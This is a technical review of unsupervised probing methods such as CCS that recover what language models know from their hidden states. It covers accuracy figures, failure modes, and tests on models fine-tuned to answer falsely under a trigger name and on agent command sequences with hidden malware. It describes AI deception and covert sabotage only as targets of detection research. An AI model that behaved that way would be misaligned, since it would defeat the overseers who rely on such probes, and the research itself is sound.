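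The model's own calibrated zero-shot answers could also determine which sign of the score means yes, by a vote over thousands of questions. This needs no labels, but it breaks the rule against using the model's outputs, and it gives the wrong sign if the model's answers are wrong more often than right. It seems a reasonable choice for a model that is merely unreliable, but it would defeat the purpose for a model suspected of systematically giving false answers.

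### Conjunctions

Burns and colleagues describe a way to find the sign without labels or outputs. Suppose the probe puts two statements, A and B, in different groups. If the grouping is right, one statement is true and the other is false, but we don't know which. "A and B" must then be false, and "A or B" true. We can therefore write "A and B" as a new contrast pair and run the same probe on it. The group the probe puts it in is the false one.

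For example, "Cats are mammals" and "22+59=237" combine into "Cats are mammals and 22+59=237", which is false no matter which half is false. Combining two statements from the same group wouldn't show which group is true, because the compound statement would belong in that group whether its statements were true or false.

The method can tolerate a fair number of mistakes. If the probe is 85% accurate, half the statements are true and the errors are independent, then about a quarter of the pairs it splits into one true and one false statement are really both true or both false. The conjunction is still false in about 87% of the split pairs, because it is also false when both statements are false. A vote over a few hundred conjunctions would give a clear result if the probe can separate true conjunctions from false ones at all.

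That condition is the one most likely to fail. Burns, commenting on proposals for extending CCS, worried that open models of the time handled conjunctions and disjunctions too poorly for a linear probe to classify them accurately. *CCS on compound sentences*, which reports about 500 evaluations, supports his concern for Llama 2 70B. Probes trained on simple sentences were unlikely to work on compound ones, or vice versa. Llama 3 70B did better and showed some transfer, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

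Bashkansky and colleagues used conjunctive logic in 2023 to make CCS fully unsupervised. Later papers by Wen and Canavan show that this idea has not replaced the usual practice of relying on a few known answers. Known answers are usually easier to get and trust, so conjunctions are best kept for cases where no answers are known.

### When most answers are the same

Normalisation assumes that "Yes" and "No" are each correct for a good share of the questions. In the example with four questions, the first coordinate records the answer word and the second records truth. If the correct answer to all four questions is "Yes", every φ(x⁺) is (5, 1) and every φ(x⁻) is (−5, −1). These are also the averages, so subtracting them leaves (0, 0) for every text, and no choice of loss can then help the probe tell true from false.

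A less extreme imbalance between "Yes" and "No" answers weakens the truth signal without removing it. If a fraction f of the answers are "Yes", the difference φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) along the truth coordinate is 4(1 − f) for those questions and −4f for the rest. Its average square, which PCA compares with that of other directions, is 16f(1 − f).

| Share of "Yes" answers | Difference when "Yes" is right | Difference when "No" is right | Average square |
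|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 75% | 1 | −3 | 3 |
| 99% | 0.04 | −3.96 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | none | 0 |

When 99% of the answers are "Yes", truth accounts for so little of the variation that PCA will probably choose some other direction. Even along the right direction, the scores for the "Yes" questions are so close to zero that a little noise pushes many of them across the cut-off. The ranking can still hold, so the order of the scores is more reliable than their signs when the mix is uneven.

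The same problem arises if a probe is trained on balanced data but its user computes new averages from an unbalanced set of questions. The training averages are safer if the new questions are of the same type as the old ones. The problem also affects the conjunction test, where nearly all the compounds are false by design, so averages taken from them alone would remove most of the signal.

### The 2026 stress test

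Canavan and colleagues suspected that standard benchmarks make unlabelled methods look better than they are. In most benchmarks, truth is the most noticeable difference between examples, the two answers are about equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that each lack one of these properties. Some contain a distracting feature, such as a professor's opinion. Others have training sets in which one answer is much more common than the other, and one dataset mixes factual questions with political opinions.

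Every method could use unlabelled examples of the hard task, labelled examples of a much easier task, and a pretrained Llama 3.1 model with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The methods compared were prompting, CCS, PCA, easy-to-hard probes and several combinations. Methods trained on correct labels served as performance ceilings.

To test uneven training sets, the researchers first varied the share of correct solutions to school mathematics problems from 0% to 100%. With only correct solutions, CCS and PCA did much worse than with a balanced set, as expected from the arithmetic above. With only incorrect solutions, they did about as well or better, which surprised the researchers. In the toy example, every false claim shifts the hidden state by the same amount, but real mistakes surely don't. Some are obvious and others could be mistaken for correct solutions, so subtracting an average may leave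 much of the variation in place. This would explain the asymmetry if correct solutions are more uniform, but nobody has tested that explanation.

The other task was closer to a real use. Each item was a sequence of ten computer commands. In the safe sequences, an AI agent honestly carried out a system administrator's task, and in the malicious ones it also downloaded and ran dummy malware. The training data were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and the aim was to rank safe sequences above malicious ones in the test set.

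When at least 99% of the training data were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model. The mix of commands can't affect this probe because it trains on comparisons of numbers, not commands. But it reached only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model, where CCS reached 0.75 with balanced data.

Imbalance is only part of the problem. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same work, report that unsupervised methods were already weak on the balanced version. They blame conspicuous features such as length, which didn't help separate safe from malicious sequences because both were about equally long. The data could also make a method look better than it is. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences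 and in none of the malicious ones, so a probe might partly detect whether the weaker model wrote any of the commands.

One possible fix is to label the training set roughly with zero-shot answers and then resample it to balance the two groups. Canavan and colleagues suggest this but did not try it, and they warn that distracting features or unanswerable questions could make the rough labels unreliable.

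Someone who can find even five malicious examples should probably label them and train a supervised probe. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), the best labelled probes had only 1 to 10 positive examples, and they did better when trained with many negatives than with a balanced set. Using many negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam emails and 0.055 on the MASK data about lying. The gain almost disappeared with 50 or more positives, and imbalance brought little or no benefit on text messages, a new kind of data, but it did little if any harm.

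### A score is not a probability

There is some basis for reading a supervised probe's output of 0.85 as an 85% chance that the answer is "Yes", because the supervised loss is lowest on average when the probe's probabilities match how often the statements are true. The CCS loss gives no such basis because it doesn't use the correct answers. It is zero whenever one statement in each pair gets a 0 and the other gets a 1, even if all the answers are wrong.

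The size of the numbers is also partly an accident of training. Schouten and Bloem point out that the length of θ doesn't affect a probe's accuracy, though it greatly affects the probe's apparent confidence. If b is zero and the two texts of a pair have projections of 1 and −1, the inference rule gives 0.73. Doubling θ raises this to 0.88, and multiplying θ by five raises it to 0.99, but the probe's answers don't change. Farquhar and colleagues mention a 2023 modification of CCS that improved accuracy although the probabilities clustered around 0.5, and they take this as a reason to doubt that the outputs are probabilities.

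Burns and colleagues list calibration among the improvements left for future work. It is routine with a few hundred labelled questions, which are used to fit two numbers, a and c, so that σ(a × score + c) matches how often "Yes" is correct at each score. The fit holds only for similar questions, and calibrating on easy ones will probably make a probe overconfident on hard ones. Without labels, the scores can only rank the questions.

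### Questions without a right answer

Even a well-ordered set of scores can mislead if some of the questions have no right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value claims, such as those about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They had a language model rewrite the political claims as answers to questions and remove anything objectively right or wrong. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, incorrect solutions low scores, and political claims scores in between.

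AUROC on the mathematics shows whether a method ranks the solutions well. To see whether it is also less sure about politics, they define

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

where G stands for the mathematics scores, P for the political scores, Var for variance and μ for the average. The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two sets. The measure is therefore the share of the total variation that comes from differences among the mathematics scores.

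Suppose half the mathematics scores are 2 and half are −2, so their variance is 4 and their average is 0:

| Political scores | Relative confidence | What the method has done |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% | Left political claims undecided |
| Half 1, half −1 | 80% | Shown less confidence about politics |
| Half 2, half −2 | 50% | Treated opinions like sums |
| All 3 | 47% | Sorted politics from mathematics |

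Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. Even 60% would mean that a method was only slightly less confident on the political questions, which have no right answer. If the two averages are equal, 60% means that the political scores are spread about four-fifths as widely as the mathematics scores.

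The methods failed in different ways. CCS largely learned to distinguish mathematical claims from political ones. Bootstrapped few-shot prompting ranked the mathematical claims well but classified all the politically liberal claims as correct. One combination of PCA components was less accurate on the mathematical claims. A supervised probe trained with a target of 0.5 for political claims did well, so the hidden states contain enough information to treat the two kinds of claim differently.

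Canavan and colleagues concede that the mixture is unrealistic, and that its two subjects differ so much that items are easy to sort by source. This partly excuses CCS's result, but classifying a political preference as a fact is still an error. A dataset in which unanswerable questions look just like answerable ones would presumably be even harder.

### When to give no answer

When probabilities are calibrated, the decision to abstain depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 90%. It would answer "Yes" when the probability of yes is above 0.9, answer "No" when it is below 0.1, and pass everything else to a person.

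Uncalibrated scores don't support a threshold like that, but they can still be used to rank questions. One can answer the questions that score furthest from the cut-off and leave the rest for people to check, choosing how many to leave based on how much time they have. For rare events, such as malicious code, it makes more sense to inspect the items ranked most suspicious than to answer yes or no for each one.

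Some questions should get no answer, whatever their score. This applies when the probe's outputs for a question are inconsistent, as with the pair (0.9, 0.8), which should sum to about 1. It also applies when the answer changes with the wording of the prompt or the random initialization of the probe. If nothing has established which of the two groups means yes, no question should get an answer, however far apart the groups are.

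The mathematics and politics test shows that a confident score is not reliable evidence that a question has an answer. Someone has to read the questions and remove matters of opinion and badly posed questions before the probe scores them, but this doesn't require labels. Questions that are too hard for the model are more difficult to remove, because people may not know which ones they are.

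## How accurate the recovered answers are

The first evidence that these steps give correct answers came from an experiment that Burns and colleagues published in 2022. On average, CCS answered 71% of the questions correctly, 4 percentage points more than the models' own answers. Most of that lead came from one model, and a probe trained with labels on the same hidden states did much better. Later experiments tested whether the method still works when a model has learned to answer falsely, and whether it works on the decoder-only models that are now standard.

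### The 2022 experiment

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoder-only, GPT-J is decoder-only, and T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have both an encoder and a decoder. The datasets cover the tone of film and product reviews (IMDB and Amazon), the topics of news and encyclopedia articles (AG News and DBpedia), textual inference (RTE and QNLI), the continuation of short stories (COPA and Story-Cloze), general yes-no questions (BoolQ) and common sense (PIQA). They drew 1,000 questions from each dataset except COPA, which has only 500, and made both answers equally common. They trained on a random 60% of the questions and tested on the other 40%.

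These are the accuracies in per cent, averaged over the ten datasets and about nine prompts for each:

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean of these five | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 60.1 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 76.8 | 62.8 | 87.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 | 90.5 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 | 77.6 |
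| Labelled ceiling | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 | 90.5 |

The labelled ceiling comes from logistic regression, an ordinary supervised probe.

The mean again leaves out T0, which had trained on nine of the ten datasets and on some of the test questions, so its outputs are better than they would be on new questions. This is a fair reason to exclude it, but with T0 included, CCS would lead the calibrated outputs by 1.2 points instead of 4.0. The paper's abstract mentions six models when it reports the 4-point gain, although the average covers five.

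T0 also shows how accurate a model's ordinary answers can be after suitable training. Its calibrated outputs match the ceiling set by training with labels, and CCS is 13 points less accurate. Training CCS on all ten datasets together raised its accuracy on T0 to 84.8%, a much larger gain than on any other model, but still below that of the calibrated outputs.

### How much of the available information CCS recovers

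Guessing gets half the answers right, so a fairer measure than raw accuracy is how far a method gets from 50% towards the ceiling:

share recovered = (accuracy − 50) / (ceiling − 50).

For CCS this is 21.2/33.7, or about 63%. Calibrated zero-shot answers recover 51% and uncalibrated ones 38%. The share for CCS is about 80% with DeBERTa and UnifiedQA, 62% with T5, and only about 41% with GPT-J and RoBERTa. These figures slightly favor CCS, because it is the only method in the table that uses the test labels to choose the better of two readings.

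CCS's lead over calibrated outputs is just as uneven. CCS is ahead by 12.7 points on T5, 5.7 on GPT-J, 2.2 on DeBERTa and 1.7 on UnifiedQA, but 2.2 points behind on RoBERTa. Without T5, its average lead would be just under 2 points. T5 and GPT-J are the two models whose outputs did little better than guessing, although their labelled ceilings were 85% and 78%. CCS therefore helped most where the hidden states contained much more information about the answers than the outputs did, but on GPT-J it still fell 16 points short of the ceiling.

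One early critic of the paper thought that zero-shot answering might be the wrong baseline. Language models are sensitive to instructions, so a prompt that described the model as giving correct answers to factual questions might have done better. The published results can be used to estimate roughly how much wording could matter. The standard deviation of accuracy across prompts was 6.1 points for calibrated outputs and 3.2 for CCS. If the accuracies of nine prompts are roughly normally distributed, the best should be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, or about 76% for both methods. Nobody can pick that prompt without labels, so this doesn't show that the outputs are as good as CCS in practice. But it suggests that much of the advantage of CCS is that a poor choice of wording lowers its accuracy less.

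The same critic also objected that 71% is far from reliable. If a method is wrong 29% of the time, a reassuring answer from it about whether an AI plans to harm people tells us little. The method might also be less accurate on such questions than on reviews and news topics, because none of the ten datasets contains similar questions. Burns and colleagues present their results as a proof of concept and list matching the accuracy reachable with labels as one of the remaining tasks.

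Traces of the answer word that survive normalisation might explain some of the method's failures, but they can't explain its average accuracy of 71%, because a probe that only recognised "Yes" would be right half the time on balanced questions.

### Transfer to other datasets

High accuracy on one dataset could come from a regularity specific to that dataset. Burns and colleagues therefore trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on every other one, including those with different answer words. For example, they tested a probe trained on product reviews, where the answers are "positive" and "negative", on whether one sentence follows from another.

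On most datasets, the transferred probes did about as well as probes trained on the dataset itself. Probes trained on the Amazon reviews averaged 71.8%, slightly better than the 71.2% for CCS without transfer. Burns and colleagues suggest that on an easy task like this one, right and wrong answers differ especially clearly in the hidden states, which makes the direction easier to find. Training on film reviews gave similar results to training on encyclopedia topics. Burns and colleagues conclude that models may represent truth in much the same way across tasks, and that CCS comes close to finding that representation without varied data.

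The transfer result is probably the most encouraging in the paper, but the scoring weakens it. Burns and colleagues chose which end of the direction meant "true" separately for each test set, so the experiment doesn't show that "true" stays at the same end. The transfer figures also need a comparison with random directions, which do well on some of these datasets.

If the target questions are hard or badly worded, it is worth training one probe on them and another on cleaner, easier questions, then comparing the two probes' answers to the target questions. Neither set of questions needs labels.

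### Training on very few pairs

CCS sometimes succeeds with only a handful of pairs, or even one. Burns and colleagues take this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature, since a less prominent one would take more data to find.

The result from training on a single pair must have relied on other texts, presumably the rest of the training set, for the averages used in normalisation. If the averages had come from that pair alone, subtracting them would have left two vectors of zeros and nothing to train on. These other texts need no labels and are easy to collect, so this is no objection to the method, but a person with only one question could not repeat the result.

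Because the pairs need no labels, a few hundred are easy to collect, and training on that many gives much steadier results than training on very few.

### Does the probe only read the model's output?

CCS is more accurate on average than the model's outputs, which is some evidence that it doesn't just recover what the model was about to say. If it did, it would be of limited use. Burns and colleagues ran two further tests in which the outputs should be a poor guide to the correct answer.

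In one test with DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, each text began by labeling a product review positive or negative and then gave the review. At the last token, CCS got 93.7% right from the hidden states, compared with 71.6% from the output.

That output should contain little about whether the opening sentence was right, because DeBERTa's most likely output for a word that isn't masked is usually the same word. To extract whatever information the output did contain, Burns and colleagues subtracted the score for "negative" from the score for "positive" at the end of each text, subtracted one text's result from the other's within each pair, and calibrated.

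The 22-point gap is good evidence that CCS does not depend on an informative output at the token it reads. It is weaker evidence that the hidden states contain information that could not be obtained from the model's outputs. The obvious way to classify a review with DeBERTa is to mask the word "positive" or "negative" and see which one the model predicts, but the test does not compare CCS with this method. The test also covers only sentiment, one of the easiest properties to recover from hidden states.

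The other test tried to mislead the models. Burns and colleagues put seven absurdly answered questions before the real one. According to these, people in the United States live for 10 years, telescopes work by eye beams, and the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should then answer the real question wrongly too, even if it "knows" better. These are the accuracies in per cent without and with the added text:

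| Model | Calibrated outputs, without | With | CCS, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 71.5 | 73.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 70.9 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 75.0 |

The paper emphasises UnifiedQA, where the outputs lost 9.5 points of accuracy and CCS gained 1.7. But no other model's outputs lost much accuracy, so the other models' results are little evidence of whether CCS resists misleading text. With DeBERTa, CCS lost more accuracy than the outputs did.

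It is also unclear how the added text affected UnifiedQA. Burns and colleagues found similar effects when they answered the seven questions correctly, and they acknowledge that the text may have reduced accuracy because it was unusual. They also checked which tokens the model rated most likely to follow the film reviews. "Positive" and "negative" ranked highest without the added text, but with it both became less likely and many numbers ranked near the top. The absurd answers also contained numbers, so Burns and colleagues take this as some evidence that the model was imitating its context. However, predicting a number after a film review is a failure to follow the question, which is different from giving a false answer while representing the correct one internally.

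Even for UnifiedQA, CCS stayed accurate with the encoder's hidden states but not with the decoder's. The safest conclusion is that hidden states far from the output can keep information that the output loses. Burns and colleagues say they did not test models that lie because they knew of no set-up for such a test.

### Models trained to answer wrongly

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) uses models that make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt but answer correctly when the name is "Alice". The errors therefore don't come from an inability to answer correctly, and a good probe should give the right answer for both names.

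Bob's answers aren't simply the reverse of Alice's. He follows a rule of his own, which sometimes gives the right answer:

| Subject | The question Alice answers | The question Bob answers instead |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum right? | Is this the right sum with its first digit raised by one? |
| Capitals | Is this city the capital of its region? | Is it the most populous city there? |
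| Hemispheres | Is this city north of the equator? | Is its longitude above zero? |
| Books | Did this person write this book? | Does the author have this first name? |
| Product reviews | Is this review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of positive words? |

For example, Bob accepts 27 + 45 = 82 and rejects 27 + 45 = 72. There are twelve such datasets, and Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models separately on each, producing 96 fine-tuned models. The eight were six sizes of Pythia (410 million to 12 billion parameters), Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. All are decoder-only.

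They also ranked the questions by difficulty, using measures such as the size of the numbers in a sum or the population of a city, and counted the easiest quarter as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. In the most important experiment, they trained a probe on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model on easy questions, where it answers truthfully, but want to know the truth about hard ones, where it may not.

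#### How they scored the probes

Mallen and colleagues measure how much of the gap between Bob's knowledge and Alice's a probe recovers:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained with the correct answers in Alice's contexts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. Both are measured against the correct answers. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. A probe that recovers 100% of the gap between them does as well as if the model had been truthful, while one that recovers 0% predicts the correct answers no better than Bob does.

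The results for the main methods were:

| Method | Labels used to find the direction? | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Yes | 75% | not applicable |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | Yes | 72% | not applicable |
| Logistic regression at the end of the question | Yes | 68% | not applicable |
| CCS | No | 54% | 15% |
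| PCA on differences | No | 54% | 36% |

(Difference in means takes the direction from the average hidden state of the false examples to that of the true ones.)

The best result in the middle column corresponds to an AUROC of 0.79, and 54% corresponds to about 0.71. When the probes were trained on all of Alice's questions and tested on all of Bob's, logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 89% of the gap, while CCS and PCA each recovered 66%. The 89% and 75% figures in the paper's abstract both come from a probe trained with labels, so they aren't evidence of what unlabelled methods can do.

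#### How unlabelled the unlabelled probes were

CCS and PCA find a direction without labels, but Mallen and colleagues used labels to choose its sign and the layer. They set the sign using the correct answers to Alice's questions. They chose the earliest layer whose AUROC, which is calculated from labels, was nearly as far above 0.5 as the best layer's on questions like the training ones. They kept the same sign for Bob's questions, which is still stricter than the 2022 practice of allowing a new choice of sign for every test set.

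Training only on Alice's easy questions uses no labels directly, but it also requires knowledge, because somebody has to know that the model answers these questions truthfully. The right-hand column of the table shows results without this restriction, which is closer to the original purpose of CCS: learning from any questions, including those that nobody can check. Here CCS recovers only 15% of the gap, with an AUROC of about 0.58, and PCA has an AUROC of about 0.65. Mallen and colleagues still used Alice's answers to set the sign.

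The method's main attraction is that it can be trained on unlabelled questions, but training it on them made it much worse. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and PCA do not benefit directly from being unsupervised. The loss varied between datasets. For product reviews, CCS fell from 93% of the gap to 28%, while for squaring numbers it stayed at about 68%.

A plausible reason is that the true answer to Alice's questions is also the answer the model is about to give, so any direction that separates one also separates the other. When Bob's questions are included, the two answers no longer always match, and both differ between the texts of a contrast pair. The hard questions probably also add pairs in which the model is uncertain about the true answer. Whatever the cause, it is better to train on questions where there is good reason to trust the model, even if the method can be used on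 others.

#### Where in the model the correct answer survives

A probe trained on labels for Bob's own questions could read the correct answers from the last layer with an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's contexts. The fine-tuning therefore kept the correct answer out of the output but left it almost intact in the hidden states, where it is hard to find without already knowing the answers.

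Early layers contained little useful information for any method. In the middle layers, logistic regression trained on Alice's questions usually kept giving the correct answers when the prompt contained Bob's name. In later layers, its answers were less predictable and sometimes matched Bob's. A probe that tracks the truth and one that tracks the model's upcoming output are equally accurate on Alice's questions, so nothing in the training data distinguishes them.

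The unlabelled probes, CCS and PCA, rarely switched to Bob's answers at any layer. If one did well on Alice's easy questions, it could be expected to do well on Bob's hard ones, whereas labelled probes were less predictable. However, the unlabelled probes were often only modestly accurate to begin with, and their accuracy often stayed modest on Bob's questions. Mallen and colleagues would like to see a supervised method with the same tendency to ignore the context.

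#### Sensitivity to wording

The unlabelled probes also proved fragile when the questions varied in style. For Mistral 7B, the researchers compared a single wording with a random mixture of at least ten, and with a set of varied wordings that all ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct. The gap recovered on Bob's hard questions was:

| Method and training data | One wording | Mixed wordings | Varied, with a standard final question |
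|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs, Alice's easy questions | 87% | 83% | 65% |
| CCS, Alice's easy questions | 67% | −1% | 52% |
| PCA, Alice's easy questions | 59% | 6% | 64% |
| CCS, all questions | 23% | −5% | 39% |
| PCA, all questions | 35% | −5% | 67% |

Mixing the wordings made the unlabelled methods fail but hardly affected logistic regression, so the hidden states still contained the information. Adding the same final question to every prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy, and PCA trained on all questions did better than it had with a single wording. These figures come from one model, but the fix is easy to apply and agrees with evidence from Jang and colleagues that asking for a judgment makes the judgment easier to read. The results support putting statements from different sources into the same prompt format before training.

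#### What the quirky models leave out

Bob's name is a clear signal that the answer will be wrong, and real prompts rarely contain one. Mallen and colleagues also changed the weights as little as they could during fine-tuning, which may have preserved the original representation of truth better than long training would. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, logistic regression on contrast pairs fell from 76% of the gap to 69%, though CCS rose from 53% to 58%.

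Contrast pairs raise a separate problem. The models were trained on prompts that stopped before the answer, but the hidden states of a contrast pair come from the answer token itself. The results therefore depend on the models handling this unfamiliar position sensibly. Mallen and colleagues consider this a limitation of their experiment and of every method that needs contrast pairs.

The experiment involves only two characters. Burns had hoped that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, such as what people believe and what the model itself believes. The critic of the 2022 paper expected many more, because models trained on human writing can play many different roles and may represent what each one would consider true. Mallen and colleagues agree that a hidden state can hold only a limited amount of information. They think it implausible that, in most contexts, a model keeps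 a separate record of what Jennifer Aniston knows. If only the most typical views are always represented, a probe would still work as long as those views tend to be true.

The most serious gap concerns models that are never truthful in the required sense. Bob's errors are visible on easy questions, and Alice supplies truthful examples. A model could instead use the same untruthful process all the time and be wrong only where nobody can check, which would leave no truthful context to train on. Lie detectors did poorly in Cooney's 2026 tests on models with hidden beliefs, which is a reason not to assume that the results for Bob carry over.

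Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when something had changed inside the model, for cases where the correct answer can't be recovered. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, fitted a normal distribution to them, and measured how far the outputs for a new question lay from its centre. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.90 using CCS probes and 0.95 using probes trained with labels. Detection was weakest on the datasets where the fine-tuned model behaved much the same for both names, which suggests that the detector responded to more than the name. Such a detector can indicate which of the model's answers need a closer look.

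### Decoder-only models since 2022

Measurements made after the poor result for GPT-J suggest that the accuracy of CCS depends more on the kind of question than on the model's architecture. The GPT-J result had given the impression that CCS might not suit decoder-only models, which most people who try these methods today will use.

The clearest evidence comes from Schouten and Bloem's experiments with Llama 2 7B. CCS was almost always right at the answer token about simple facts, including Spanish–English translations (99%), and also did well on product and film reviews. Accuracy on Entailment Bank, a set of science statements, was lower (79%) and less stable. On COPA and RTE, CCS was hardly better than guessing.

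Four of these datasets also appear in the 2022 experiment: the two sets of reviews, COPA and RTE. The average over the four is 73%, but the method nearly succeeded on two and nearly failed on the other two. Some runs scored as low as 45%, which would be impossible if Schouten and Bloem had picked the better reading on the test questions, because the better of two opposite readings always scores at least 50%. Their scoring therefore seems to have been stricter than in 2022, which makes their successes more convincing.

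The model may have had the knowledge even where the probe failed, since on both COPA and RTE a second direction did better than the first. Better-worded pairs might make that knowledge easier to find. But someone who had only questions like those in RTE, and no labels, would have got a probe no better than a coin flip and had no way to measure its accuracy.

Wen and colleagues tested CCS in 2025 on tasks that are closer to what people want from current models. They compared it with their own method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), which uses the model's outputs. The accuracies in per cent were:

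| Task | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| Judging answers that may repeat misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 |

Wen and colleagues report CCS's accuracy with the best layer and the better of the two signs for each task. This favors CCS, because a user could not identify either without labels. Accuracy varied considerably between layers, so a user who had to choose one in advance would probably have done worse. The TruthfulQA comparison is not entirely fair to CCS, because ICM's consistency rule for that dataset used information from the labels. Alpaca is an odd test for a truth probe, since the better reply may not be the truer one. The mathematics result is the most informative, because every solution is either right or wrong. On that task,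 CCS scored 10 points lower than another method that used no labels.

CCS can also find directions for properties other than truth, and tests of this give some further evidence about newer models. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) applied CCS to pairs made up of a harmful statement, such as a racist or sexist claim, and a safe one. They added "Yes" and "No" to each statement, trained CCS at every layer of 16 models, and checked whether its scores separated the harmful statements from the safe ones.

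In the larger models (versions of Llama 3 8B and of Gemma with 2 or 9 billion parameters), accuracy was at least 75% in 28% of layers and above 62.5% in about half. In models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, only 1.6% of layers reached 75%. One dataset was built almost entirely on the word "not", which appeared in about half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones, so its presence alone could not separate them. When Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with a meaningless string, the probes' scores for opposite statements became much less coherent in the larger models. This suggests the probes depended on the meaning of the negation.

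The median accuracies of encoder and decoder models differed by only 0.9 percentage points in this study, though the decoders varied more. This fits the view that architecture isn't the main obstacle, but it isn't strong evidence, because many layers of the small models were near chance, and two sets of near-chance results will have similar medians whatever the architecture. The task also differs from the one Burns and colleagues set. A model can represent the difference between harmful and acceptable claims without representing whether either is true.

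Accuracy seems to improve with model size. Mallen and colleagues found that the average gap recovered on Bob's hard questions rose with the capability of the underlying model, across labelled and unlabelled probes. This suggests that current open-weight models would do better, but the newest models in these tests of CCS date from 2024. Canavan and colleagues' stress tests with Llama 3.1 also showed that good benchmark results may not carry over to less tidy data. The published accuracies are therefore at best a rough guide for newer models. Testing CCS on a few dozen questions with known answers, similar in kind and wording to the real ones, will give a better estimate than any benchmark average.

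## When the probe finds something other than truth

Most of the accuracies in the last section come from datasets in which truth is the most noticeable difference between the two texts in each pair. Farquhar and colleagues asked what happens when it isn't. They proved that the CCS loss cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-no property of the questions. When they planted other properties in the prompts, the probes often learned those instead. Later researchers have found the same problem in less artificial data, and their remedies work only some of the time.

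### What the CCS loss cannot distinguish

The first theorem takes only a few lines to prove. Let h be any rule that assigns a 1 or a 0 to each question. It could be whether the question contains a digit, or the result of a coin toss. Now take a probe that outputs p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Substituting these into the loss and the inference rule gives

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0,

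confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0,

p̃(q) = ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h.

The probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answers match h exactly. If h records whether the question contains a digit, the probe answers "No" to "Are cats mammals?" and "Yes" to "Is 22+59=237?", both of which are wrong.

A real probe's loss is always above zero, because the sigmoid only approaches 0 and 1, but no particular loss value is unique to truth. By the second theorem, for any probe and any way of assigning yes and no to the questions, there is another probe that gives those answers and has exactly the same symmetrised loss. The new probe keeps both probabilities wherever the original already gives the desired answer, and replaces each probability p with 1 − p everywhere else. For example, (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8), and the loss is 0.02 either way. Sign ambiguity is the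 special case in which every question flips.

Neither theorem shows that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe could produce these outputs. The proofs let a probe output anything for each question, whereas a linear probe's outputs all depend on the same θ and b. This is a weak restriction on a small training set, though it matters much more on new questions. With 600 pairs in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can usually sort the training questions into almost any two groups with a loss near zero.

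Roger found signs of this kind of overfitting in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. CCS probes sometimes had a loss above 0.20 on test questions, which is worse than the loss of a probe that gives every text a probability of 0.4. They often rated both texts of a pair as true, or both as false. Their answers were still mostly correct because the right text usually got the higher probability.

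The theorems therefore do not establish what CCS finds in practice, but they show that a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found truth. Farquhar and colleagues add that what CCS finds depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, and that they know of no robust argument that any of these makes it more likely to find knowledge.

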